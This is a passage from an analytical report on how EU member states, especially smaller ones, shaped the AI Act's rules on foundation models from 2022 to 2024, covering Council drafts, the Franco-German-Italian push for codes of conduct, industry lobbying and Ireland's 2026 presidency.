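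Slovenia's definition of AI had mentioned generative AI, and the Council's December text did too a year later. The text's rules on general-purpose systems treated them mainly as components of other companies' products, but millions of people were soon using ChatGPT directly. The text would have required OpenAI to make clear to users that they were talking to a machine. Because people could also use ChatGPT for recruitment and other high-risk purposes, it would eventually have had to meet the requirements for such uses, once the Commission had adapted them. The Council had no position on whether developers should test such systems for dangerous capabilities before release.

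Sweden took over the presidency in January 2023 but could not start negotiating because the Parliament did not have a position yet. The Parliament's committees had planned to vote in the first quarter, but the full Parliament adopted its text only on 14 June, just over two weeks before Sweden's presidency ended. Sweden could have asked the other governments to update the Council's position in the meantime. But it had little reason to reopen a unanimous agreement before it knew what the Parliament wanted, especially since any change might have led governments to seek changes to other parts of the text.

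The Parliament's delay gave it time to react to ChatGPT, and its text included a separate article on foundation models. The Council's position had not changed by November 2023, when a presidency note still described it as Article 4b, the Czech solution, and contrasted it with the Parliament's new article (Council of the EU). Governments had spent more than a year working on general-purpose AI in the working party, but their agreed text did not address the issue the Parliament had now raised. Before the fourth trilogue, Spain had only outlines of a possible compromise on foundation models, "without concrete drafting proposals", according to another Council note.

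## What did smaller states do when France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models?

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy asked the EU to govern foundation models through codes of conduct alone. The main press reports of the dispute do not name any smaller state that joined them, and the government of the Netherlands, a mid-sized state, told its parliament that codes alone would not be enough. By 1 December the member states' ambassadors had let Spain, which held the Council presidency, negotiate on a draft with binding duties. The European Parliament then won stricter duties for the most capable models, and in early 2024 Belgium, which had taken over the presidency, refused to reopen the deal.

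### How the dispute began

Spain had been adjusting the Council's position since it took over the presidency in July 2023. Ambassadors revised the Council's mandate on 14 July, 19 September and 20 October, according to a presidency note (Council of the European Union, 2023). Spain proposed a tiered approach to foundation models, with stricter rules for "high-impact" models, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. The Council's 2022 position had instead made a developer's duties depend on whether people could use its system for high-risk purposes.

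Some experts and legislators wanted to set the threshold for the upper tier by number of users, while others objected that smaller models could be just as risky, according to BusinessLIVE's press report *EU countries thrash out their position on foundation models* (2023).

The talks ran into trouble on 9 November, at a meeting of the telecommunications working party. According to Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk*, some participants opposed any regulation of foundation models, and the Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. The Parliament has no seat in the Council's working parties, so its representatives presumably cut short a separate meeting with the presidency.

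On 18 November France, Germany and Italy put their alternative in writing. Agence Europe reported that developers would follow a code of conduct and publish technical data sheets on their models, including intended uses and the results of bias studies. A European body would draw up guidelines. The three governments called this "mandatory self-regulation", but a developer that ignored the code would at first have faced no penalty. Sanctions would have followed only after systematic breaches had been properly analysed, according to extracts from a Euractiv report in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU: France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct*.

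France, Germany and Italy argued that the risks come from how people apply AI, not from the technology itself. The Council's 2022 position rested on similar thinking, but it would eventually have put binding requirements on developers, so the three governments were asking for weaker rules than they had agreed to a year earlier.

Their argument also works better for some risks than for others. The EU can deal with unfair recruitment software by regulating recruitment, but rules on use won't stop people from planning cyberattacks with a model's help, because those people will ignore the rules. The Parliament also objected, Bertuzzi reported, that exempting the most powerful models would leave the whole regulatory burden on smaller companies. That should have mattered to governments whose companies mostly build on other firms' models.

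The paper met with hostility in the Parliament, where one official called it "a declaration of war", according to the same Euractiv extracts. Spain was more accommodating. Carme Artigas, its secretary of state for AI, said negotiators should be open to changing the proposed rules as long as they kept the transparency requirements, according to IAPP's *Countries offer conflicting resolutions on EU AI Act negotiations snag* (2023).

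The negotiators made no progress on foundation models at a technical meeting on 27 November. The Parliament would accept a code of conduct only if all providers also had some basic legal duties. For models with systemic risk, it also wanted binding rules on cybersecurity, evaluation, testing and environmental impact. The presidency replied that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct, Agence Europe reported.

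### Spain's draft of 28 November

The next day Spain sent the ambassadors a draft that went beyond codes of conduct. Its note was restricted at the time but is now in the public register of the Council of the EU. Spain could not have offered the draft's terms to the Parliament the day before, because a presidency can only offer what the governments have authorised, and they had not yet discussed the draft.

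Under the draft, every provider of a general-purpose model would have had to:

- evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods
- document its training and testing
- inform the companies that build on it
- have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data
- make AI-generated content detectable as such.

The draft would also have required providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. Spain assured the governments that the draft contained "only very limited obligations".

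The draft gave France, Germany and Italy part of what they wanted. Providers could show they met their duties by following a code of practice approved by the Commission, or by other adequate means, including self-regulation. A footnote suggested mentioning model cards, a common form of the technical data sheets the three countries had asked for. But the duties themselves would be in the law, which was the main thing the three opposed.

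Spain also asked the governments whether they could accept measuring energy consumption as a topic for the codes of practice, and an exemption for open-source models without systemic risk. It also asked whether they would let a new AI Office inside the Commission supervise general-purpose models, while the AI Board got a larger advisory role.

Spain's last question was about whether the Commission should make later changes through implementing acts or delegated acts, an issue several smaller states had cared about since 2021. The Council and the Parliament disagreed on this in six places. Spain wrote that it would insist on implementing acts, because they give member states more of a say, but would probably have to concede some of the six. It asked each government which ones were critical.

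The ambassadors discussed this on 29 November and 1 December. France took the hardest line on 1 December, and other countries were "somewhat more flexible", according to Table.Media's press report *AI Act: dispute over foundation models and GPAI before the trilogue* (2023). Spain was confident that it could bring France, Germany and Italy back behind the Council's mandate.

According to a later presidency note from the Council of the EU, the ambassadors granted the presidency its mandate at those two meetings, and the mandate included a threshold of 10^26 operations for models with systemic risk. Such a threshold is useful only if heavier duties apply above it. The request to keep rules for foundation models out of the law had therefore failed inside the Council several days before the last trilogue began. The ambassadors may have changed other parts of the draft, and the note does not mention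 how each of them reacted.

### How the draft changed before adoption

The final trilogue lasted from 6 to 8 December. Negotiators had provisional terms on general-purpose AI by early 7 December, then spent much longer on police use of AI, according to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*.

A leaked draft from 6 December, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, helps date the changes. The table compares it with Spain's draft and the law the EU adopted in 2024.

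| Issue | Spain's draft, 28 November | Leaked draft, 6 December | Adopted law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing threshold for systemic risk | 10^26 operations | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Threshold based on users | 10,000 registered business users in the EU | None | One of the criteria for designation by the Commission |
| Who must evaluate their models | All providers | Providers of models with systemic risk | Providers of models with systemic risk |
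| Adversarial testing | No duty | Models with systemic risk | Models with systemic risk |
| Sources of systemic risk that providers must assess | Sale and use | Development, sale and use | Development, sale and use |
| Safety and fundamental rights in the definition of systemic risk | No | Yes | Yes |
| How the Commission changes the computing threshold | Implementing act | Delegated act | Delegated act |
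| Energy consumption | Possible topic for codes of practice | Separate reporting duty for models with systemic risk | Item in the technical documentation |
| Open-source models without systemic risk | Question to governments about an exemption | Exemption from two documentation duties | Exemption from two documentation duties |

Most of the changes had appeared by 6 December, so the negotiators must have prepared them in the days before the trilogue, after the ambassadors saw Spain's draft.

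The lower threshold is the easiest change to interpret. A model trained with nine times the computing power of the adopted threshold would still have fallen below the threshold in the Council's mandate.

Spain's draft was stricter than the adopted law in some respects, however. It would have made all providers, including small companies, evaluate their models. Its article on procedure also treated the two thresholds as alternatives, so a model with 10,000 business users could have faced the heavier duties even if its training had used relatively little computing power. The adopted law requires more of the companies with the most capable models and less of everyone else. This puts the effort where a serious failure seems most likely, but whether it is safer overall depends on how well computing power predicts danger.

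### Which changes came from the Parliament?

The new testing duties most likely came from the Parliament. On 27 November it demanded binding rules on evaluation, testing and environmental impact for models with systemic risk. Spain's draft the next day did not include adversarial testing and mentioned energy use only as a possible topic for codes. By 6 December both had become duties for exactly the group of models the Parliament had named. The separate duty on energy was later dropped, while the duty on adversarial testing remained.

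The 10^25 threshold was a compromise. Belgium, which took over the presidency in January 2024, told the ambassadors that it was higher than the Parliament had first wanted and lower than the Council's 10^26, according to the Council of the EU note of 26 January. The Council therefore moved by a factor of ten, but the note does not give the Parliament's original figure, so it is impossible to tell which side moved further.

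The switch to delegated acts also matched the Parliament's position, but Belgium explained that only delegated acts could legally be used to change the computing threshold or the method for classifying the most capable models. This is presumably because the threshold is written into the law, so changing it amends the law, while an implementing act only carries the law out. In all other cases, the text kept the choices in the Council's mandate.

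The smaller states kept most of the control over later decisions that Denmark, the Netherlands and Slovakia had wanted since 2021. There are two exceptions, both important, in the rules on which models count as the most capable. Governments can only veto changes to those rules afterwards.

It is harder to say who narrowed the duty to evaluate models. The Parliament had asked for evaluation only where there was systemic risk, so the change matched its position. It also matched the interests of France and Germany, which had young AI companies to protect. The Commission may also have suggested it. The leaked draft marks its changes against a "Commission compromise proposal v2", so the Commission had written at least two versions of the compromise.

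### What the Dutch government wanted

The Dutch government's position is well documented because members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, kept asking about it in writing. The government's answers are public and more reliable than a diplomat's anonymous account, but they don't show what its ambassador said in Coreper.

The Dutch government's first set of answers, dated 20 October 2023, is in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2023) of 30 October. The government was then fairly close to the position that France, Germany and Italy later took. It preferred the Council's approach, which focused on what people could use a system for, to the Parliament's, which focused on the underlying model. It also thought companies could carry out some duties, such as mitigating risks, more effectively for a specific system than for the model inside it.

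But it also thought that some of the more complex general-purpose systems could create risks in any context, and that the law should set requirements for those systems or possibly for the models behind them. Its suggestions ranged from monitoring and "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct to external audits or checks by regulators. A month later, France, Germany and Italy proposed something close to the first of these options.

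The far-right PVV party wanted the Dutch government to side with Germany, which had circulated a paper on general-purpose AI and foundation models in early September. The government said it knew the paper but did not say which parts it agreed with. When the liberal VVD party asked how its position compared with those of France and Germany, the government replied that it could not discuss other countries' positions because they were not public.

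By 1 December the Dutch government was much firmer. In answers in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2023) of 22 December, it wrote that foundation models can carry inherent risks and that the AI Act should address them by placing proportionate duties on providers. This contradicted the claim by France, Germany and Italy that the risks lie in how people apply AI.

The government wanted all foundation models to meet transparency requirements, so that developers building on them would have enough information to do so safely. It preferred that providers also be required to analyse and mitigate risks, at least for larger and more complex models that could cause systemic risks. It also wanted strong European supervision. It accepted that codes of practice could spell out the legal duties if backed by a solid enforcement mechanism, but considered codes "insufficient" as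 the only safeguard.

The Dutch government did not explain why its emphasis had changed, but one likely reason is that it was answering a different question. In October it was describing options in an open discussion. By late November the three large states had proposed codes of conduct without initial sanctions, and the centrist D66 party had asked the government to promise not to accept self-regulation as enough. The government's answer came close to that promise but did not make it explicitly.

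Most of the Dutch position cannot have affected the text, at least not through these answers, because Spain's draft of 28 November already contained the main elements. The Dutch government may have been describing a draft that it had just read and liked.

On 1 December the Dutch government wrote that the definition of systemic risk should cover risks to public safety and human rights. Spain's draft mentioned neither. It referred to damage to "products, capital and services" and to society as a whole, and to risks to national security, public policy and public health. The leaked draft of 6 December added safety, public security and fundamental rights, and the adopted law kept safety, security and fundamental rights.

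The order of events fits Dutch influence on the change, which matters because it determines which dangers providers have to look for. But there are other good explanations. The whole Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so a lawyer in any of the institutions could have noticed that two of the three were missing. The Parliament also had good reason to ask for fundamental rights. The Dutch government was probably one of several parties asking for the change, and it is not certain that it raised the point in the Council at all.

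There is evidence that another Dutch request influenced the law. By 20 October, following a motion in its parliament, the Dutch government had asked the Spanish presidency to consider watermarks for AI-generated content that draws on copyrighted material. Spain's draft of 28 November required providers to mark all AI-generated content in a machine-readable way. The negotiators later moved this duty to the article on transparency, where the adopted law applies it to providers of AI systems. The request came before the draft, but that does not prove influence, because the request was narrower than the duty and others may well have asked for the same thing.

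### Was there a fourth opponent?

France, Germany and Italy needed one more government to block the law. *Agence Europe*, *BusinessLIVE* and *Table.Media* named only these three as opponents of binding rules, but that is weak evidence about the other 24 member states. Reporters concentrated on the largest countries, and a small government that opposed binding rules had little reason to say so in public, since France was already making the argument and taking the criticism.

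Some evidence suggests that the opposition was wider. On 21 November, Table.Media expected no qualified majority in the Council for regulating foundation models, because France, Germany and Italy had rejected it. Its journalists may have expected at least one more government to withhold its support, but they may equally have overlooked the rule that a blocking minority needs at least four states, as other commentators did. The Dutch government also told its parliament that "several" member states had shared their positions informally, in writing or otherwise, but these may just have been the same three.

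The mandate of 1 December is better evidence because it shows what the governments did when they had to decide. If a fourth state had joined France, Germany and Italy in refusing to negotiate on binding duties, Spain could not have claimed the Council's support. So either no fourth state was willing to join them, or the three gave way before that was tested.

If France, Germany and Italy wanted to block the draft but could not find a partner, the other 24 governments, most of them small, saved the binding rules by declining to join them. But if the three only wanted a better bargaining position, the smaller states' votes mattered less. France's behaviour in the following weeks suggests that it, at least, would have welcomed a partner.

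Neither case shows that the smaller states cared about the safety of frontier models. A government could support the mandate because it wanted strict rules, because it trusted the presidency, or because it wanted to finish the law before the European elections in June 2024. BusinessLIVE reported on 4 December that the Act might otherwise be shelved for lack of time. The Dutch answers are valuable because they give reasons that concern risk.

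### Belgium refuses to reopen the deal

The dispute continued after the agreement of December 2023. Before the winter break, France, Germany and Italy declined to endorse it in Coreper because they had not seen the final text, according to *Technical efforts underway to push AI Act across the finish line*, an update from the law firm Bird & Bird. President Macron said it was "not a good idea" to regulate AI more than other countries do. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, complained on 27 December that strict hurdles for large foundation models would disadvantage new and smaller companies, according to Akin Gump's *Germany, France, and Italy to Agree on Common Position* (2023).

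In January Belgium held a series of technical meetings, mainly to finish the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. It presented the final text on 24 January and scheduled the ambassadors' vote for 2 February. Bertuzzi reported that most governments kept their reservations at the January meeting because they had not had time to read everything.

Two days later Belgium sent the ambassadors the full text of the deal with a ten-page summary, which the Council of the EU has since made public. Belgium wrote the summary partly to win votes. In it, Belgium described one new duty, an assessment of effects on fundamental rights, as a "light version" that was "relatively easy to comply with". Immediately after giving the threshold of 10^25, Belgium added that the Commission would have to adapt the threshold as technology developed. It also noted that providers of general-purpose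 models could not be fined during the first year after the rules applied. This partly met the request of France, Germany and Italy for no sanctions at the start, although Belgium did not attribute it to them.

France still wanted changes, and the office of its economy minister, Bruno Le Maire, called for new negotiations with the Parliament, but Belgium answered that there was no time, according to PYMNTS's *EU Member Countries Unanimously Approve Groundbreaking Artificial Intelligence Act Amid Controversy*, which summarises a *Politico* report. Bertuzzi described Belgium's offer as "take it or leave it". France also tried to delay the vote, but Belgium kept to its timetable to leave time for legal editing and to limit last-minute lobbying.

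This is the clearest case in the Act's history of a small state using the presidency against a large one, but Belgium's influence was limited. It controlled the schedule but did not move the text towards its own earlier requests, and a source told Agence Europe that there were few late changes of any kind. With elections in June, delay would have helped the opponents, and reopening the text would have been risky for everyone. Some members of the Parliament were already attacking the deal's rules on facial recognition, so new talks could have gone well beyond foundation models.

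A different presidency might have done the same, since every presidency likes to finish a major law. But the refusal protected the duties for the most capable models when the EU's two largest states wanted to loosen them.

The timetable also strained small administrations, which had nine days between the January meeting and the vote to check a long, technical law. Slovakia had complained in 2021 that it had too little time to review just 29 articles.

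Belgium's firmness would not have been enough if the large states had stayed united. Bertuzzi reported that they gave way mostly for domestic reasons. Wissing was isolated within the German government. Italy had no leading AI start-up to defend and did not want a public row about AI while it chaired the G7. In France, the economy ministry was critical, but the culture ministry wanted to protect copyright holders and the interior ministry was satisfied with the exceptions for the police. Kroet (2024) reported in *EU countries approve technical details of AI Act* that the outcome nevertheless remained uncertain until the end.

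### What did France get in return?

French officials said they had changed their position "because we have been heard". Agence Europe reported that France had secured regular updates of the threshold for systemic risk and a reference to trade secrets in a recital. By contrast, Open Future wrote in *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024) that France had backed down on both of its remaining objections: that the threshold was too low and that the duty to publish a summary of training data was too broad.

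The drafts mostly support Open Future. The threshold stayed at 10^25, and the Commission's power to update it had been in Spain's draft since November. However, in the leaked draft of 6 December the Commission "is empowered" to amend the threshold, while Belgium's note of 26 January described an obligation. France may have obtained this change, either in the trilogue or afterwards.

It is unclear whether an obligation to update the threshold helps France. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But Belgium's note said the updates should reflect the capabilities of the most advanced models, which is a reason to raise it as those models grow.

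France also obtained a declaration from the Commission on 2 February, which it later summarised for the Council. The Commission promised to consult companies, to balance trade secrets against the rights of copyright holders, and to keep the rules up to date, particularly the criteria for classifying general-purpose models. These are political promises about how to apply the law and don't change providers' duties.

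### Austria and Slovakia put their objections on record

Austria was the only smaller state that reporters named as a possible opponent before the vote on 2 February. Together with France, Germany and Italy, it could have blocked the law. But its objections were about data protection, according to OODA Loop's extract from *Politico*, and were opposite to France's.

Austria gave its reasons in a national statement for the final vote, included in the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It considered the exceptions for live facial recognition by the police too broad. It wanted the EU to ban, in principle, emotion recognition, the sorting of people by biometric data, and police use of facial recognition on recorded images. It also objected to the rules on personal data in regulatory sandboxes, but did not mention general-purpose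 models.

Austria was a poor partner for France, even though a coalition that included both would have had enough votes to block the law. Governments can block a law for different reasons, but France and Austria would then have had to agree on what to change, and the French interior ministry liked the police exceptions that Austria wanted to cut.

Like Austria, the Netherlands wanted tighter limits on facial recognition. In its answers of October 2023, the Dutch government supported exceptions for the police but thought that the Council had worded three of them too broadly. It wanted to allow live facial recognition to protect people's lives only if the threat was imminent, and to remove threats to "health" from the list. It also wanted to delete a clause that covered any crime with a maximum sentence of at least five years under national law, because a country might one day make homosexuality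 such a crime. The adopted law meets all three requests: the threat must be imminent, health is no longer listed, and a fixed list of crimes replaces the open clause. The Parliament had pushed harder in the same direction, for a complete ban.

The final vote was a formality. The Council of the European Union recorded that the ambassadors cleared the text on 15 May 2024 and the ministers adopted it unanimously on 21 May. Only France and Austria attached statements, and a later version, the Council's *Utkast till Europaparlamentets och rådets förordning om harmoniserade regler för artificiell intelligens* (2024), listed no others. In its statement, France repeated the promises the Commission had made in February.

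Austria also wanted to extend the Commission's power to add uses to the high-risk list, in order to protect consumers, whereas the Netherlands and Slovakia had questioned the Commission's powers to change the law. Austria thought this power was too narrow because it covered only new uses within the eight existing areas. Connected products and virtual assistants fit into none of those areas, so they would stay off the list even if they turned out to be dangerous.

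Slovakia had made its own statement at the ambassadors' vote in February. According to Bertuzzi, it asked for clearer definitions of key terms, alignment with international rules, and the option of national rules on AI that people use outside work. The last request continued an argument it had made in 2021 about uses of AI that the Act leaves unrestricted.

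## Which industrial interests shaped national positions, and what was traded?

France and Germany opposed binding rules in November 2023, arguing that the rules would hurt their AI companies. Most smaller member states had no model developer to defend. Their firms mainly bought AI models or built products on them, so their governments had an economic reason to want the safety duties placed on the developer. The Dutch government gave roughly that reason in public, but other governments took positions that did not match their economic interests. There is no documented case of a smaller state accepting weaker safety rules in return for something its industry wanted.

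### The companies that France and Germany defended

IAPP reported that France and Germany cited companies like Mistral and Aleph Alpha when they led the resistance to binding rules. Mistral, a Paris start-up, launched in May 2023 and raised €105 million within four weeks. It had 18 employees that autumn, according to *Byte by byte*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and one of Mistral's co-founding advisers, wrote that the proposed rules would in effect prohibit European language models. Aleph Alpha, Mistral's German counterpart in Heidelberg, had just secured funding commitments of $500 million. Both companies feared falling further behind American and Chinese competitors, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

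The rules would not necessarily have hurt European AI companies. Taylor Wessing pointed out that the tiered approach then under discussion would have placed the heaviest duties mostly on non-European providers. The think tank The Future Society counted about ten companies in the top tier, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. A start-up with 18 employees might have welcomed rules that applied mainly to its largest rivals. But Mistral wanted to catch up with those rivals, and if it succeeded, it would have faced the same duties with far fewer staff.

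France's change of position since 2022 also looks less abrupt in light of its industrial interests. Mistral did not exist when ministers adopted the Council's position in December 2022. That text exempted small and medium-sized companies, probably including one of Mistral's size, from its duties for general-purpose AI. The Parliament's article on foundation models had no such exemption.

### Who should pay for testing?

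Suppose that 200 European firms build products on one American model. If the developer tests the model properly for €1 million and passes on the entire cost, each firm pays €5,000. If each firm has to test the model itself, it pays €50,000, for a total of €10 million, and the tests would be worse because the firms cannot see the training data or the model's weights. These figures are invented, but they show why a government whose companies are all customers might want duties for developers. A government with a developer at home has to weigh the customers' savings against the developer's costs and delays.

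Large developers, by contrast, wanted a division that left most of the compliance work to the companies that put models to use. Microsoft told the Commission in March 2023 that the law should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", according to minutes that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained.

However, customers may lose far more than €50,000 each if a developer leaves the market. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply, then withdrew the threat. About 150 European companies signed an open letter warning of disproportionate costs and liability for firms "developing and implementing" foundation models. One of its initiators chaired the board of Airbus, an aircraft manufacturer. Another was Cédric O, so the letter is not independent evidence of what customers thought, but it shows that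 some large customers expected to lose from rules on their suppliers.

Two governments' records also fit the argument poorly. Italy joined France and Germany in November 2023 although it had no leading AI start-up to protect. In 2021 Slovenia, which had no large model developer either, drafted the exemption that left all the duties with companies building on somebody else's model. Slovenia's draft is perhaps easier to excuse than Italy's position, because few European firms depended on general-purpose models before ChatGPT.

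### Four smaller states with different stakes

The Netherlands, a mid-sized state, fits the argument best. In December 2023 its government wanted every foundation model to come with enough information for other developers to build on it safely. In the Tweede Kamer's *Fiche* (2024), a public assessment of the Commission's plans for AI start-ups, the government wrote that companies outside the EU had invested billions in general-purpose models, so most development took place there. It expected these models to become central to many industries, and saw a risk in relying on foreign ones that might not match European norms and values.

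The Netherlands wanted strict duties for existing foreign developers, but it also hoped to have developers of its own. The same assessment welcomed public investment in European models and listed a European open-source foundation model among the projects the government would help finance. The government had budgeted €75 million for its share of priority projects under an EU digital programme.

The Finnish town of Kajaani hosts LUMI, one of Europe's most powerful supercomputers. The Helsinki start-up Silo AI used it to train an open-source language model called Poro with researchers from the University of Turku. About 15% of Finnish firms used AI in 2023, according to Eurostat, nearly twice the EU average and almost the same share as in Denmark, which ranked first.

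Finland might therefore have sided with France, but the reports of the November dispute do not name it as an opponent of binding rules. One possible reason is that the heavier duties were far from touching its industry. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, in the training data. Poro had about 34 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens:

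6 × (34 × 10^9) × 10^12 ≈ 2 × 10^23 operations.

Poro's training compute was about a fiftieth of the threshold in the adopted law and a five-hundredth of the threshold in the Council's mandate. Developers of models that size had little to fear from the systemic-risk rules unless they planned to grow quickly. In July 2024, three weeks before the Act entered into force, the American chipmaker AMD agreed to buy Silo AI for about $665 million.

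Czechia seems to have had a different preference. It has no large model developer, but manufacturing makes up an unusually large share of its economy. A company that builds AI into a machine can be the legal provider of a high-risk system, even if another company developed the model. Such a company benefits most directly from a narrow definition of AI and a short high-risk list, and the Czech government did argue for a narrower definition. Moving duties to the model's developer is the company's second-best outcome. That may be why the Czech presidency could accept postponing the developer's duties in 2022, although it is hard to separate Czechia's own wishes from its role as chair.

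Ireland has no AI developer comparable to France's Mistral, but it hosts the EU headquarters of Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. More than 100,000 people in Ireland work in technology, according to The Brussels Times' *Leaked AI proposal, open letter, Google drinks* (2026). Two companies, thought to be Apple and Microsoft, paid almost 40% of the country's corporate tax in 2024, about €11 billion. *The Irish Presidency of the Council of the European Union* (Dempsey and Marchese, 2026), written by two critics of Ireland's record, states that Microsoft reported $47 billion of pre-tax profit there. This is roughly $7 million per employee in Ireland, compared with an average of $375,000 per employee worldwide.

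The ambassadors gave Spain a mandate with binding duties, so Ireland either supported it or did not press its objections far enough to stop it. If a country's position followed from the companies it hosts, Ireland would have been the fourth opponent that France, Germany and Italy needed. Ireland's treasury may have had little at stake in this dispute, because tax revenue depends on where companies book their profits, and a duty to test models hardly affects that.

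### What did the companies ask governments for?

Most figures on lobbying cover the Parliament and the Commission. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 277 meetings on AI that members of the Parliament registered in 2023, up to mid-October, of which 185 were with companies or trade associations. Of 97 meetings of senior Commission officials, 84 were with industry, twelve with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. The technology sector's declared lobbying budgets grew from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million. These numbers measure access, not whether the meetings changed anyone's mind.

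There is no similar count for the 27 governments. But under its freedom of information law, Sweden released papers that Google, Microsoft and Meta had sent to member states during the trilogues. This shows that Sweden's records are easier to obtain, not that the companies put special pressure on it.

Comparing the requests in these papers with the adopted law gives a mixed result:

| Request | Did the adopted law grant it? |
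| --- | --- |
| Google, September 2023: cover only the most capable models, and only in high-risk uses | No. Every general-purpose model carries some duties, whatever its use |
| Microsoft, 13 October: cover only the most capable models | Partly. Only models with systemic risk carry the heavier duties |
| Google, mid-October: drop the tier for advanced models | No |
| Microsoft: remove references to independent experts | Yes. Providers may evaluate their own models |
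| Google, Microsoft and Meta: no duty to disclose copyrighted training material | Mostly no. Providers must publish a summary of their training content |
| Google and Meta: no reporting of environmental impact | Partly. Energy consumption is an item in the technical documentation |
| Microsoft: disclose AI only in images, audio and video | No. Chatbots must also make clear that they are machines |

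The companies' greatest success was avoiding independent checks. In October 2023 negotiators were considering regular outside vetting of the most capable models, and the Dutch government had mentioned external audits as one option. Spain's draft of 5 November still contained auditing obligations, according to Taylor Wessing. Two weeks later the Commission offered a softer compromise, and the draft Spain sent to the ambassadors on 28 November did not require outside audits. This was a considerable loss for safety, since a developer under commercial pressure has reasons to judge its own model leniently.

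Microsoft had asked for the change, and so had the US government, which suggested in August that the experts need only be "sufficiently" independent. But France, Germany and Italy then rejected binding rules altogether, which gave the Commission a separate reason to soften the text. The timing therefore does not show who caused the change.

Meta contributed a 134-page table in the format that the trilogue negotiators used. It put its own wording in the column that the negotiators used for the draft agreement, and justified each change. Such a document could be especially useful to a ministry that lacked time to draft its own amendments, as Slovakia's did in 2021. There is no evidence that a smaller state copied any of it.

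### Where did industrial aims enter the law?

Developers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from two documentation duties, including the duty to inform firms that build on their models. The Netherlands had wanted that duty to cover all foundation models. A firm can download an open model and test it, but it cannot learn from the weights how the developer chose the training data or which tests the model failed. To qualify for the exemption, developers must publish some information that replaces part of what the firm loses.

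The Parliament's text had exempted open-source components but not open-source foundation models. On 28 November 2023, Spain asked the other governments whether they could accept an exemption for these models, and one appeared in the leaked draft eight days later. The French company Mistral stood to gain, because it had released its first model openly that September. It is reasonable to infer a concession to France, but the documents do not record one, and other countries also had an interest in open models. Finland's Silo AI also stood to gain, and the Dutch government was about to help finance an open model.

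The Act gives small companies simpler documentation forms and lower maximum fines, but the same safety duties. The maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is usually €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, it is whichever is lower. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million whose recruitment software breaks these rules would therefore face a maximum fine of €60,000 instead of €15 million.

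In the 2020 paper and the Dutch comments of 2021, governments asked for guidance and checklists for small firms, not lower fines. The Council's 2022 position included lower fines for small firms but did not name the governments that had proposed them, so no trade is documented. The lower fines also did little for Mistral. The 2024 law sets fines for providers of general-purpose models in a separate article, which applies the higher maximum to companies of every size, and it dropped the 2022 exemption for small model developers.

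A company that tests a system in a regulatory sandbox is not fined for breaking the Act if it keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. It remains liable for any damage, and the authority can stop the tests. The sandbox replaces some deterrence with supervision, which works only if the authority has people who understand the system. This is hard for small administrations, and in 2026 the EU gave its members more time to set up sandboxes.

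The Commission had included sandboxes in its 2021 proposal, so no government had to bargain for the idea. Denmark and Belgium successfully asked for developers of general-purpose AI to be mentioned, but neither country appears to have given anything up in return. The later requirement that every state have at least one sandbox matched the Parliament's position.

**Public computing.** On 24 January 2024, the Commission proposed upgrading the EU's shared supercomputers and opening them to AI start-ups. Belgium presented the final text of the AI Act to the other governments the same day. The timing may suggest that the computers were offered in exchange for France's and Germany's votes, but it does not prove this. The Dutch assessment noted that some large member states had strengthened their cooperation on AI in industrial policy and considered it a priority.

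But the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had announced the idea in September 2023, two months before the dispute over foundation models. The Dutch government also expected member states in general to welcome the plan, because all of them saw a need to compete. When the programme chose its first seven sites in December 2024, four were in the smaller states of Finland, Greece, Luxembourg and Sweden, and none was in France. The programme may have made the Act easier to accept, but the evidence for a deal is weak, and computing time does not reduce any safety duty. A later plan for much larger public "gigafactories" had stalled by November 2026, according to Stanciuc's *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (2026).

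### Can Ireland chair digital negotiations impartially?

Ireland's ties to technology companies became the subject of a European dispute when Ireland took over the Council presidency in July 2026. More than 50 academics asked it to step aside from digital and corporate tax negotiations and let Lithuania, the next country in line, chair them. *Open letter calling for Ireland to recuse itself from digital matters*, published by the Dublin research group AIAL, cites Ireland's weak enforcement of data protection law and its tax arrangements for multinationals, and refers to "insurmountable conflicts of interest".

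Peter Burke, the enterprise minister, rejected the charge. He pointed out that this was Ireland's eighth presidency and said that the country had "a very strong track record of being an independent, honest broker". Micheál Martin, the Taoiseach (prime minister), gave the same assurance. Photographs then emerged of Burke at dinner with Meta executives at the US ambassador's residence in Dublin, which did not reassure his critics. Dempsey and Marchese cite an Irish newspaper report that the dinner was about the presidency's digital agenda.

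The government consulted more widely than most before its term. It invited the public to comment on its priorities and received nearly 500 submissions, according to The Good Lobby's *Can transparency compensate for a conflict of interest* (2026). However, its October AI summit was invitation-only and gave prominent speaking slots to Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Carolan's *At Ireland’s AI Summit, Tech Industry Dominates as Civil Society Sits Out* (2026).

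The most specific accusation concerns a leaked draft that the privacy group noyb obtained on 21 September. The draft is for a companion to the AI Omnibus that would change the EU's data protection rules. It would let companies train AI on personal data without consent, on the basis of their own "legitimate interest". The Brussels Times reported that member states had removed this clause from the main text in June and that Ireland put it back. A campaigner at Corporate Europe Observatory argued that the Irish version went further than the Commission's own proposal.

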